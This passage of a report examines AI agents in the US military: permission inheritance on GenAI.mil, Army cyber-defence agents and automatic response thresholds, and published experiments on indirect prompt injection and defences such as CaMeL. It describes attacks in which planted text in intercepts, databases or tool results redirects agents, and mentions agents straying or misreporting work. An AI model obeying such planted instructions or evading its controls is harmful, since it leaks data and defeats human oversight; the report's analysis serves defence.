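The simplest way to give an agent permissions is to let it inherit those of the person using it. This stops a junior clerk from using the agent to read a general's files. But an agent that the general uses to format memos can read everything the general can, because its permissions are not limited to what the task requires.

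Sharing an agent adds to the risk. Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*, a manual for the commercial version of the tool, warns that people who receive a shared agent can query its uploaded files even if they have no right to open them. Data that the agent reaches through a connector, a live link to another system, remains subject to each user's own permissions. Another version of the manual, *Share an agent*, applies the warning to all of an agent's data sources. The Pentagon may have chosen stricter settings for GenAI.mil.

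Suppose the commercial settings apply at an air base, where a budget analyst builds an agent to help colleagues with travel claims. She uploads the travel rules, and adds a spreadsheet of last year's claims so that the agent can give realistic examples. The original spreadsheet is in a folder that only four people can open, because it lists the reason for each trip and some reasons are medical. She then shares the agent with the 60 people in her squadron.

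A sergeant asks the agent how other people have claimed for long stays near a hospital. The software searches the uploaded files, finds three matching rows in the spreadsheet and adds them to the model's input. The model replies with an example that includes a colleague's name and his treatment. The software checked that the sergeant was allowed to use the agent, but it did not check the folder's access list, because the analyst had uploaded a copy of the spreadsheet.

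Under the intersection rule, the sergeant's own rights should have limited the search. Without that limit, the agent became a confused deputy. A connector that checked the sergeant's rights would have returned nothing from the spreadsheet. The analyst could also have avoided the problem by uploading made-up claims.

In Google's commercial product, an administrator can approve or deny a request to share an agent, but would have to open the spreadsheet to notice anything wrong here. Connectors also need care. In a forum post, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a user of the commercial product reported that a test account could read a whole database table through the app without permission to open it directly. The user then found that the table needed an extra column of access information. This is one person's complaint, and the cause was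 probably a setting rather than a software flaw, but a busy office could easily make the same mistake.

Eventually the analyst moves to another base. If the portal ties the agent to her account, closing the account may break a tool that 60 people rely on. If the agent isn't tied to her account, it keeps answering from last year's rules and from a spreadsheet that nobody still in the office remembers. The many little-used agents on GenAI.mil matter because an abandoned agent can still expose data.

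Even if the analyst removes the names and medical details, claims that are individually unclassified can reveal too much when combined. Someone who asks the agent to group trips by place and week might learn that a dozen missile technicians booked rooms near the same small airfield. That answer might need to be classified as secret, and the agent would have written it on a network not approved for secret information.

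### An inventory of agents

To trace the sergeant's discovery back to its cause, an investigator would need a record of what the travel agent was at the time.

| Record | Entry for the travel agent | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The analyst's post and its current holder | Finding someone who can explain the agent and switch it off |
| Model version | The exact release of Gemini | Repeating the sergeant's question on the same model |
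| Instructions | Each version of the text, with dates | Checking whether the agent had orders to omit names |
| Tools | File search only | Ruling out that the agent emailed or altered anything |
| Data sources | Travel rules and the claims spreadsheet | Finding the origin of the medical details and the people affected |
| Expiry date | One year after the last review | Finding out whether a review was overdue |

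The inventory has to keep old entries because a leak may be discovered months later, after someone has edited the instructions or Google has replaced the model. Investigators would also need the log of questions and answers to learn who else saw the medical details.

The Pentagon has announced no requirement to keep any of these six records for agents on GenAI.mil. It may have internal rules, and the portal presumably stores some of the information anyway, such as the account that created each agent. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense mentioned a framework with clear operational boundaries, but the public account does not specify them. Harper reports that in September, six months after Agent Designer launched, Stanley said the department was looking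 at how to map its agents' workflows. Together with the conflicting official totals, this suggests that the Pentagon did not yet have a full inventory, which Australia's security manual already recommends.

Without an inventory, responsibility falls mostly on the person using the agent. The instructors at Tinker told staff that they remained accountable for verifying an agent's output and that commanders kept the authority to decide. Verification helps when an agent misquotes a rule, but the travel agent's answer was accurate, so the leak would still have happened even if the sergeant had checked every word. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that a commander must own every authority and risk because an agent cannot answer for its actions, but a squadron commander can hardly do that without a list of the squadron's agents.

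### The case for wide access

Pentagon officials want everyone to use these tools for practical reasons. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a science and technology official, says the department had lost good people to a resignation programme while the war with Iran was adding to its work. He had told a depleted team to write a report for Congress with GenAI.mil, and the team called the result its best in five years. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has spoken of spending five hours drafting a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

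Officials also argue delay is dangerous. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, told a conference in the spring that the military could not take five to ten years to adopt something new while its adversaries moved ahead. His colleague Robert Malpass said people anywhere in the department could now build AI tools around their own work. That is probably the best argument for letting staff build their own agents, because a budget analyst already knows which travel questions come up, while a central programming team would have to ask.

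The evidence for the savings is thin. It is mainly stories from officials promoting the platform, and Glassman said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. The savings don't require loose permissions, even if they are as large as he believes. The Pentagon could apply each user's rights to uploaded files and switch off any agent that nobody renews after a year. Neither measure would slow down many people, especially if a large share of the agents are barely used.

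### Using AI to classify information

These permissions all depend on correct labels. To decide whether someone may open a document, software compares the document's classification with that person's clearance. If an official marks a secret convoy schedule as unclassified, the software can work correctly and still release it to someone without clearance.

The Pentagon now wants AI to help assign classification labels. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot to begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions,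 the first rulings on whether information is secret and at what level. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models ACME would use, and the published description does not show that ACME is an agent rather than a decision-support system.

The Pentagon has good reason to try automating classification. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, and in an August notice the Air Force blamed their outdated software for high error rates and frequent over-classification. Over-classification keeps information from units and allies that need it. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with mislabelling and that most information is probably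 not very sensitive.

Wallin also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that adversaries might obtain wrongly released material through allies with weaker security. Faster declassification would give an adversary more harmless-looking pieces of information to combine. He questioned whether the pilot was long enough.

Software is also likely to repeat its mistakes. Officials who mislabel documents will probably make different errors, but a model that misreads one kind of convoy schedule may mislabel every schedule in that format. People and agents would then gain access to all of them without anyone changing a permission. To contain such an error, the Pentagon would need to record which version of ACME proposed each label, which classification rule it applied and which official accepted it. Investigators who found one bad label could then search for every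 other document that the same version had labelled under the same rule.

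## US Army agents that defend networks

Most of the agents that staff built on GenAI.mil produce text for a person to check. US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, is training agents to work on the network itself. The Army is also paying companies for agents that could disconnect a computer from it. This section covers these two defensive efforts. The command also has an offensive programme, and *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes its plans for agents that hack adversaries' systems.

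The Army's case for such agents draws heavily on a wargame in April 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario in which a Pacific crisis in 2027 becomes a cyber war and an adversary's AI keeps adapting its attacks to the Army's defences. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said afterwards that it was unrealistic to tell people to patch faster. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said the Army was already very good at using AI to detect intrusions and now needed agents that respond to them.

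The wargame was a discussion among officers and technology executives, so it did not test whether agents would have stopped the attacks. The executives also had products to sell. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services among the participants, and the company won one of the resulting awards six months later.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April and revealed it in August. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* describes a team of eight to ten people who build agents for jobs that soldiers and civilians already do. The jobs include data engineer, exploitation analyst and host analyst (someone who looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers). Eubank said the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimic human workflows.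 By August, the command was using agents to play the attacker in security tests, and 17 "agentic mission elements" and other teams were searching the network every day. In October, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that the task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents.

Eubank outlined the training in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Like a soldier, each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and the task force trains it to the same standard as a person. The agent practises in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the real network, while a person watches it carry out missions. When it makes a mistake, it learns the correct method and goes back for retraining. Over time, the command lets agents work inside the Army's real network.

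A governance board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). The command bases its restrictions on what human operators have learned over the years and lifts them gradually, much as the six cyber agencies recommend. Neither the command nor the agencies have announced a pass mark, such as a number of missions that an agent must complete without error.

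In October, Eubank said that all work was still "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person approves each action before it happens. But he had also described people as "in and on the loop", and a person on the loop only watches and can step in. Ceder reports that the agents check in with their human team daily. A daily check-in is enough for an agent that searches logs and writes up its findings, but too late for one that can disconnect machines.

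The agents' speed makes their work harder to check. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check-in covers about three months of an officer's work. The reviewer can read only a sample of that work or a summary that the agent may have written.

Retraining also complicates the board's decisions, because retraining a model to fix one mistake can damage skills it already had, which rarely happens when a soldier learns a new procedure. The board's approval therefore applies only to the version that people watched. If the command retrains the agent, it should rerun the earlier tests before giving the new version the same permissions.

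### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to buy agents that respond to intrusions automatically. In August 2026, the Army asked companies for an Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). It received more than 100 submissions and narrowed them to ten, then two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Army awarded Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an IT contractor, a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Task Force Secure, another unit in Army Cyber Command, will run the system.

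Army officials differ on how much autonomy they want at first. The solicitation's summary in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* calls for an "autonomous" system that executes defensive actions automatically. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh describes agents that respond with a human operator and perhaps later on their own, and he acknowledges that policy and legal questions remain open.

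Suppose a sensor reports that a finance clerk's laptop is copying files from a server at three in the morning. IRON would combine the alert with other information, such as whether the clerk is on night duty, and judge whether the threat is genuine. If its confidence passed the threshold for isolating a laptop, IRON would command a policy enforcement point to cut the laptop's connections and record the action in a service ticket. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* gives Tychon, which manages computers across a network, and Microsoft Defender, an antivirus tool, as examples of enforcement points.

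IRON's commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The solicitation's summary also mentions isolating hosts (individual computers). These actions carry quite different risks, since a temporary firewall block expires on its own but a faulty patch can stop a program from working on every machine that receives it.

### A threshold for automatic action

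The Army wants administrators to be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine IRON's level of response. A sensible threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of blocking a machine when there is no attack, and L the loss from failing to block a real one. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

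p > C / (C + L)

This assumes that a correct block costs nothing and stops all of the loss. The figures below are invented.

| | Clerk's laptop | Command server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong block (C) | 1 | 200 |
| Loss from a missed attack (L) | 20 | 300 |
| Threshold, C/(C + L) | 1/21, about 4.8% | 200/500, or 40% |

IRON should isolate the laptop even when an attack is unlikely, because a wrong block only inconveniences a clerk. Isolating the server requires much stronger evidence. Still, the 40% threshold is probably lower than many officers would choose, and more than half of the blocks at that threshold could be mistaken. Waiting for near-certainty would do more harm, because on these figures a missed attack is worse than a wrong block.

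The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, which matters for the "risk continuum" that the Army began considering after the wargame. Under it, agents might have more autonomy in war than in peace. Breaking Defense quotes Pugh suggesting that the Army might have a different appetite for risk during a conflict. In war, a missed attack does more harm (L), but so does cutting off a headquarters by mistake (C). If C and L both double, the threshold stays at 40%. If C rises to 1,200 during an operation while L stays at 300, the threshold rises to 80%, and the agent should have less freedom than in peacetime.

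The formula leaves out the option of asking a person. Suppose an officer always judges correctly, but checking an alert takes time valued at 1 unit, and an attack on the server does 50 units of damage during the wait. Asking has an expected loss of 50p + 1. For the server, the lowest expected loss comes from ignoring alerts when p is below 0.4%, asking the officer when it is between 0.4% and about 80%, and blocking automatically above that. For the laptop, asking is never worthwhile, because the loss from using the officer's time equals the loss from a wrong block.

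Response tiers can apply this reasoning by allowing low-harm, reversible actions on modest evidence and reserving more harmful ones for strong evidence or a person's decision. If attacks become faster, they do more damage during the wait, which strengthens the case for automatic blocking. When all 300 units of loss occur before the officer can answer, the threshold for blocking automatically falls back to 40%.

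Tiers limit the harm from a single action but not from many actions together. Isolating a laptop may belong in the lowest tier, yet an agent that isolates 2,000 laptops in a morning has shut down a base. The Army would therefore also need to cap how many machines IRON can isolate in an hour without approval.

### Why most alerts can be false

To apply these thresholds, IRON needs the probability that an alert is a real attack, which is different from the detector's accuracy. For example, if ten of a million events are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless events will produce about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so each alert has about a 1% chance of being a real attack.

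| | Attacks | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alerts | 9.9 | about 1,000 |

About ten of the roughly 1,010 alerts are real, so a given alert has about a 1% chance of being an attack, which is below even the laptop's threshold of 4.8%. If IRON treated the detector's 99% as its confidence in each alert, it would isolate about 100 machines for every one under attack.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a detector that found all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. To reach the laptop's threshold, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to about 200 per million events. To reach the server's 40% threshold, it would have to cut them to about 15 per million.

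Combining evidence is a better way to raise the probability that an alert is a real attack. If a second detector of the same quality examines the 1,010 alerts, it will flag nearly all of the ten real attacks and about one of the false alarms. An event flagged by both detectors then has about a 91% probability of being an attack, which is high enough to isolate the server automatically. This calculation works only if the detectors make mistakes independently. If both react to unusual night-time activity, for example, both will flag the same clerk on night duty.

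The solicitation's summary describes IRON as a "context filter", and such a filter would probably be most useful for adding independent evidence. But running a large model on every event would be expensive, and Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber warfare products, asked companies to keep down the price of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A cheaper detector will therefore probably screen events first, in which case the model could not catch an attack that the detector missed.

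The share of alerts that are real also depends on the number of attacks. If a major offensive produced 1,000 attacks per million events instead of ten, the same detector would raise about 990 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about half would be real. This higher share is a better reason to allow more automatic action in wartime than a greater willingness to accept risk. An administrator could keep the threshold at 40% and let the estimated probability that an alert is real rise with the evidence.

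IRON's probabilities also have to match reality. About 40% of the alerts it scores at 40% should turn out to be attacks. The Army can check this only by investigating a large sample of alerts, and real attacks are rare. The Army's attacker agents could stage more, but those will show how well IRON detects the Army's own methods, which may differ from a foreign state's.

An adversary who learns the thresholds may avoid an automatic block by staying just below the server's threshold. The adversary could also imitate an attack on a server the Army needs, so that IRON disconnects it. An adversary will time such false alarms for when C is highest, but the formula treats false alarms as accidents.

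### Enforcement points, kill switch, undo and audit trail

Sending every command through an established enforcement point limits what IRON can do. If Defender accepts only an "isolate" command from IRON, a confused or compromised agent cannot use Defender to delete files. But an enforcement point that carries out every authentic command from IRON will also carry out a harmful one. Network management tools can reach thousands of machines, so an attacker who controlled IRON could quickly disable them. The enforcement points need limits of their own, such as a list of servers that no agent may isolate without a person's approval. More broadly, Sok warned companies that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed.

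In the solicitation, the Army also asks for a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds. If IRON had queued a faulty patch for 5,000 machines and an officer noticed after the first 50, the switch could keep the patch from reaching the rest, but it would not repair those 50. If IRON carried out its commands the instant it chose them, the switch would have nothing to stop. High-impact actions therefore need a deliberate delay, even if only 30 seconds, which loses some of the speed the Army is paying for.

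Officers must also be willing to use the switch, even though it stops correct responses along with mistaken ones. An attacker might provoke a series of embarrassing false blocks to get someone to turn off automatic responses before the real attack begins.

The undo function reverses commands that IRON has sent to the enforcement points. It can restore traffic after a mistaken firewall block by removing the rule, but it cannot deliver a warning that an air-defence unit missed while its server was offline. Patches are harder to undo, because removing one may require a restart and won't recover data that the faulty version corrupted. When the tool isolates a computer, it must keep a management channel open, or the order to reconnect will never arrive. Undoing a correct block by mistake lets the intruder back in.

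The Army wants a complete and automated audit trail, with IRON creating or updating a service ticket for every action. Investigators could use the trail to find a faulty rule before it causes more wrong blocks, though the trail would not stop a wrong block as it happens. The tickets would also omit attacks to which IRON did not respond, which may be the most damaging failures. To investigate a failure of this kind, the Army would need a record of the alerts that IRON dismissed, the score it gave each one, and the threshold in force at the time.

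The record of thresholds also matters for responsibility. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue that when software responds faster than people can, people make the real decisions when they design the system rather than when it acts. Their main example is an electricity grid, where a defence system may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds. A regulator who later asks who isolated it may find that no person did, and responsibility is spread among designers, operators, vendors and owners.

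Griffin's adjustable thresholds could narrow that search. If IRON wrongly isolates a server at an estimated probability of 45%, the investigator can ask who set the threshold at 40%, what costs that person assumed and who approved them. The investigator would also need to ask the vendor and whoever tested the system whether 45% was a reasonable estimate.

### Treating an agent like a human operator

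Eubank's guiding principle is to treat each agent "just like a human operator", with narrow duties and limited freedom. An agent can then have the same permissions as a human in the same role. A human host analyst, for example, needs to read records from many computers but not to rewrite firewall rules. Named roles also help investigators. If a host analyst agent changes a firewall, they can see at once from the log that something is wrong, and they can question the role's human supervisor.

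But training an agent in a work role does not replace permissions enforced outside the model, so Eubank goes too far in saying that, because the command trains every agent this way, "there's no rogue things going on here".

The comparison between agents and soldiers fails when the command copies an agent. Each soldier has to qualify separately, but the command can test one host analyst agent and then run 500 copies. If the test misses a flaw, all 500 copies will have it. Each running copy also needs its own identity in the logs.

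Human supervision also relies on people working slowly enough for someone to stop a mistake. A soldier who misunderstands an order and starts disconnecting computers might get through 20 before a colleague intervenes, while an agent with the same permission could disconnect thousands in that time. The same access therefore gives an agent far more power than a soldier, unless the command also limits how many actions the agent can take per minute.

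Copies also share weaknesses, so they are poor at correcting one another. This matters especially in network defence, where agents must read material that attackers wrote, including emails and file names, as well as log entries created by an intruder's actions. An attacker who finds wording that misleads one copy can use it against all of them.

The command could reduce this risk by using different models for agents that check one another. It would also need the governance board to approve how fast agents can act and how many copies can run, along with which data and tools they can access.

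### The claim that no agent has strayed

After Sok called the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "reality check", Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". He credited the tight framework around them. His claim may well be true, since the agents have narrow roles and people check their work. The command has also avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost, and less capable agents may find fewer ways around their restrictions.

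An outsider can't judge the claim without knowing what counts as straying. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has clearly strayed, but the term may not cover an agent that reads a file outside its task or reports a search it never ran. For the claim to be reliable, the command would also need to have checked the agents' reports against the network's own logs of their connections.

The number of missions matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that 17 agent teams each ran one mission a day for 60 days, and none of the 1,020 missions strayed. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on the true rate of straying would be about 3 divided by 1,020, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, one mission would stray about every 20 days. The rule assumes that reviewers would notice every case and that the missions were independent. The second assumption is doubtful if the teams used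 copies of one agent.

Deliberate tests would be stronger evidence than a record with no incidents. The command could plant false instructions in log files, leave a forbidden password within an agent's reach or give an agent a task it cannot finish without breaking a rule. It could then publish the number of tests and how often the agents misbehaved. The command's own attacker agents could run many of these tests with little effort, though people outside the task force should design some of them.

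Even a good result would apply only to the agents and restrictions in the test. The command intends to reduce the restrictions over time, and if software prevented an agent from leaving its role, the test doesn't show what the agent will do once some of those restrictions are lifted. The record also provides little evidence about Griffin, whose agents will come from other developers and are meant to act on the network by themselves.

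## Experiments on keeping untrusted text from using an agent's permissions

Agents that defend networks have to read log entries that intruders helped to create. An agent that assists intelligence staff constantly reads intercepted enemy messages, web pages that strangers can edit, and reports from friendly partners that may quote either. An enemy who suspects that a headquarters feeds intercepted traffic to a language model can transmit a message written for that model.

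Correct credentials don't prevent prompt injection. An agent that obeys planted text is genuine and logs in with its own valid key, so it becomes a confused deputy even though every identity check works.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often such attacks work. In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios such as sorting email and fixing code. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a typical enemy, the attackers could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But an enemy can try many times. If each of 500 planted messages had an independent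 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92%.

### Training the model and filtering its input

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, or filter out suspicious text before the model reads it. Both approaches did well in early tests, which used a fixed set of attacks. Twelve published defences then failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where attackers could revise their text after each attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

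Kurakin's team, at Google DeepMind, has since built a stronger attacker. Sixteen agents search for wording that works, share notes, and make up to 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the target model is booking a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds if the model makes an unrelated call that records someone's blood pressure and heart rate. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Argon itself resisted the attack in 66 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it in ten. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted it in one scenario each.

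The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a finished product might do better. They also chose harmless calls as the attacker's goals, to test whether a model obeys text it should ignore rather than whether it recognises danger. This makes the models look weaker than they would against an obviously malicious instruction, but the test suits military work fairly well, because a misdirected request for truck batteries looks as harmless as a genuine one.

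The results also depended heavily on the attacker. Within the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted practically every time when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked it, but 87% of the time when it attacked itself. A model's security score can therefore become outdated when someone releases a better attacker, even if the model hasn't changed.

Filters have a similar problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve its text. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the improved ones succeed. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed. The loss could be worse in intelligence work, because intercepted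 military traffic contains many orders, which a filter may mistake for injected instructions and delete.

The wording of an analyst's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, the improved attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. They succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details. An analyst who writes "deal with whatever the partner's report asks for" lets anyone quoted in that report choose the agent's actions.

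### Enforcing rules outside the model

Software outside the model can block a tool call no matter how persuasive the planted text is. One such system, Progent, limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, improved attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% with no defence. Progent reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by at most seven percentage points.

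*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which the experimenters assume that an attacker already controls the model and insert the malicious call themselves. Limits on delegated authority cut the success rate of malicious calendar entries from 97.5% to 30%. The remaining attacks probably succeed because an agent that needs to create legitimate calendar entries must have permission to create entries.

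A rule about tools cannot settle such cases, because the same call may be legitimate or not depending on where its details came from. For example, two requests to transfer batteries can differ only in the delivery address, which came from the sergeant in one case and from a stranger's web page in the other. To tell which request is legitimate, software has to track where each address came from.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

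*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines two language models and an interpreter to keep untrusted text from using an agent's permissions. The planning model receives only the trusted request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program of tool calls. The second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result where the planning model cannot read it.

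The interpreter also labels every result with its sources and the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of all the call's inputs against a policy, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a lieutenant in a division's intelligence cell types, "Summarise today's intercepts and the partner's report on the river bridge, and send the summary to the watch officer." One intercept contains a planted instruction for any AI system to send the cell's other reports to an outside address. The planning model writes a four-step program before any model reads an intercept.

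| Step | Sources on the label | Permitted readers on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch today's intercepts about the bridge | Enemy radio (untrusted) | Intelligence cell, watch officer, allied liaison officer |
| Fetch the partner's report | Partner (untrusted) | Intelligence cell, watch officer |
| Have the reading model summarise both | Enemy radio and partner (untrusted) | Intelligence cell, watch officer |
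| Send the summary to the watch officer | The interpreter checks the summary's label | The watch officer is a permitted reader, so the call goes ahead |

The reading model may well follow the planted line, but it has no tool for sending anything, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary. The interpreter then runs the rest of the program. The program's only send command takes its recipient from the lieutenant's own request, so nothing goes to the outside address.

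The labels catch problems that a fixed plan would miss. The summary draws on both documents, so only people allowed to read both can receive it. If the lieutenant had asked the agent to copy in the allied liaison officer, the interpreter would have blocked that message even though no attacker was involved.

Labels also matter if the lieutenant asks the agent to send the summary to "the contact named in the partner's report". The program must then take the address from untrusted text, and anyone who altered the report could redirect the summary without adding a step to the plan. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would hold the message until the lieutenant confirmed the address.

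### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. Both are grouped into office work, the chat service Slack, banking and travel. Pairing each task with every goal in its group gives 949 test cases. Researchers count how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how many of the 97 tasks it completes without an attack.

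*SecureClaw* (2026) compares three systems on a set of 629 such pairs.

| System | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many tasks as the other two systems. One of those two, SecureClaw, was almost as secure as CaMeL, and it keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each step after reading the last result. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison themselves, using adapted versions of the other systems.

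CaMeL did better when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and without attacks, completing 49. In the tests by Ma's team, it was the most effective of the ten defences overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. The reduction evidently varies a good deal with the model and the set-up, so an armed force would have to measure it on its own work.

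Much of the loss comes from fixing the plan before reading any data. If an intercept mentions an unfamiliar call sign, an ordinary agent can look it up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model allowed for it in advance. The lieutenant could read the summary and make a second request. That keeps the protection, but a person then has to direct each step of the investigation.

Longer tasks need much longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about five calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than filters and similar lightweight defences, because writing a whole program takes longer than choosing one tool.

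Zero successful attacks is still a more convincing result for CaMeL than for a filter, because CaMeL doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a small experiment in which SecAlign, which trains models to resist injections, failed to stop reworded attacks. Separating the planner from the reader stopped all 210 attempts on a small Llama model and preserved nine out of ten tasks. But the plan in those tasks did not depend on the web page's content, which is the easiest case for CaMeL.

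The interpreter also has to track where data came from correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case it can miss. Suppose the lieutenant's program sets a message's priority to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" if the reports mention a crossing. If they don't, the priority stays "routine" and may keep its trusted label, even though the enemy's silence about the crossing determined it. The calculus is a formal language for agents, with a proof that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted.

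### Passing work between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the lieutenant's agent passes the summary to a separate agent that sends out reports, and both agents run CaMeL. The first agent writes "Send this to the watch officer", followed by the summary. The second treats the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model reads any text the enemy planted in the summary.

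In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three GPT-5.2 agents that handled job applications. An instruction hidden in a database led the last agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider, although each agent ran CaMeL as intended.

Multi-CaMeL, a proposed remedy, splits each hand-over between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed variables. The instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool. All such material goes in the variables, which the receiving planner cannot read. The test divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran the 949 cases on five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These were fixed attacks, though, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with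 no defence, so the test was probably too easy for the newest models.

On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. These runs enforced the fixed plan but no policies on data labels. Adding policies would stop more attacks but would probably also block more legitimate work.

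When an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the agent above it carried on because its plan was already fixed. This failure would be serious in intelligence work, where yesterday's traffic at the river bridge could be reported as today's.

None of these experiments used a military task. The closest is in *CaMeLoT*, which Nikolaou's team wrote partly at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Before any part of a CaMeL plan runs, CaMeLoT checks the plan against rules about what must happen and in what order. One rule is that an agent may not isolate a computer until the incident-response team has approved. The US Army would need a similar rule for Project Griffin.

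The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent in a security operations centre, designing them to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Because the plans were designed this way, the result is weak evidence of how often agents write unsafe plans. In a further test, a user who claimed to be short of time told the agent to skip the required approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a rule requiring approval also guards against a hurried or disloyal user.

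### Delegated credentials

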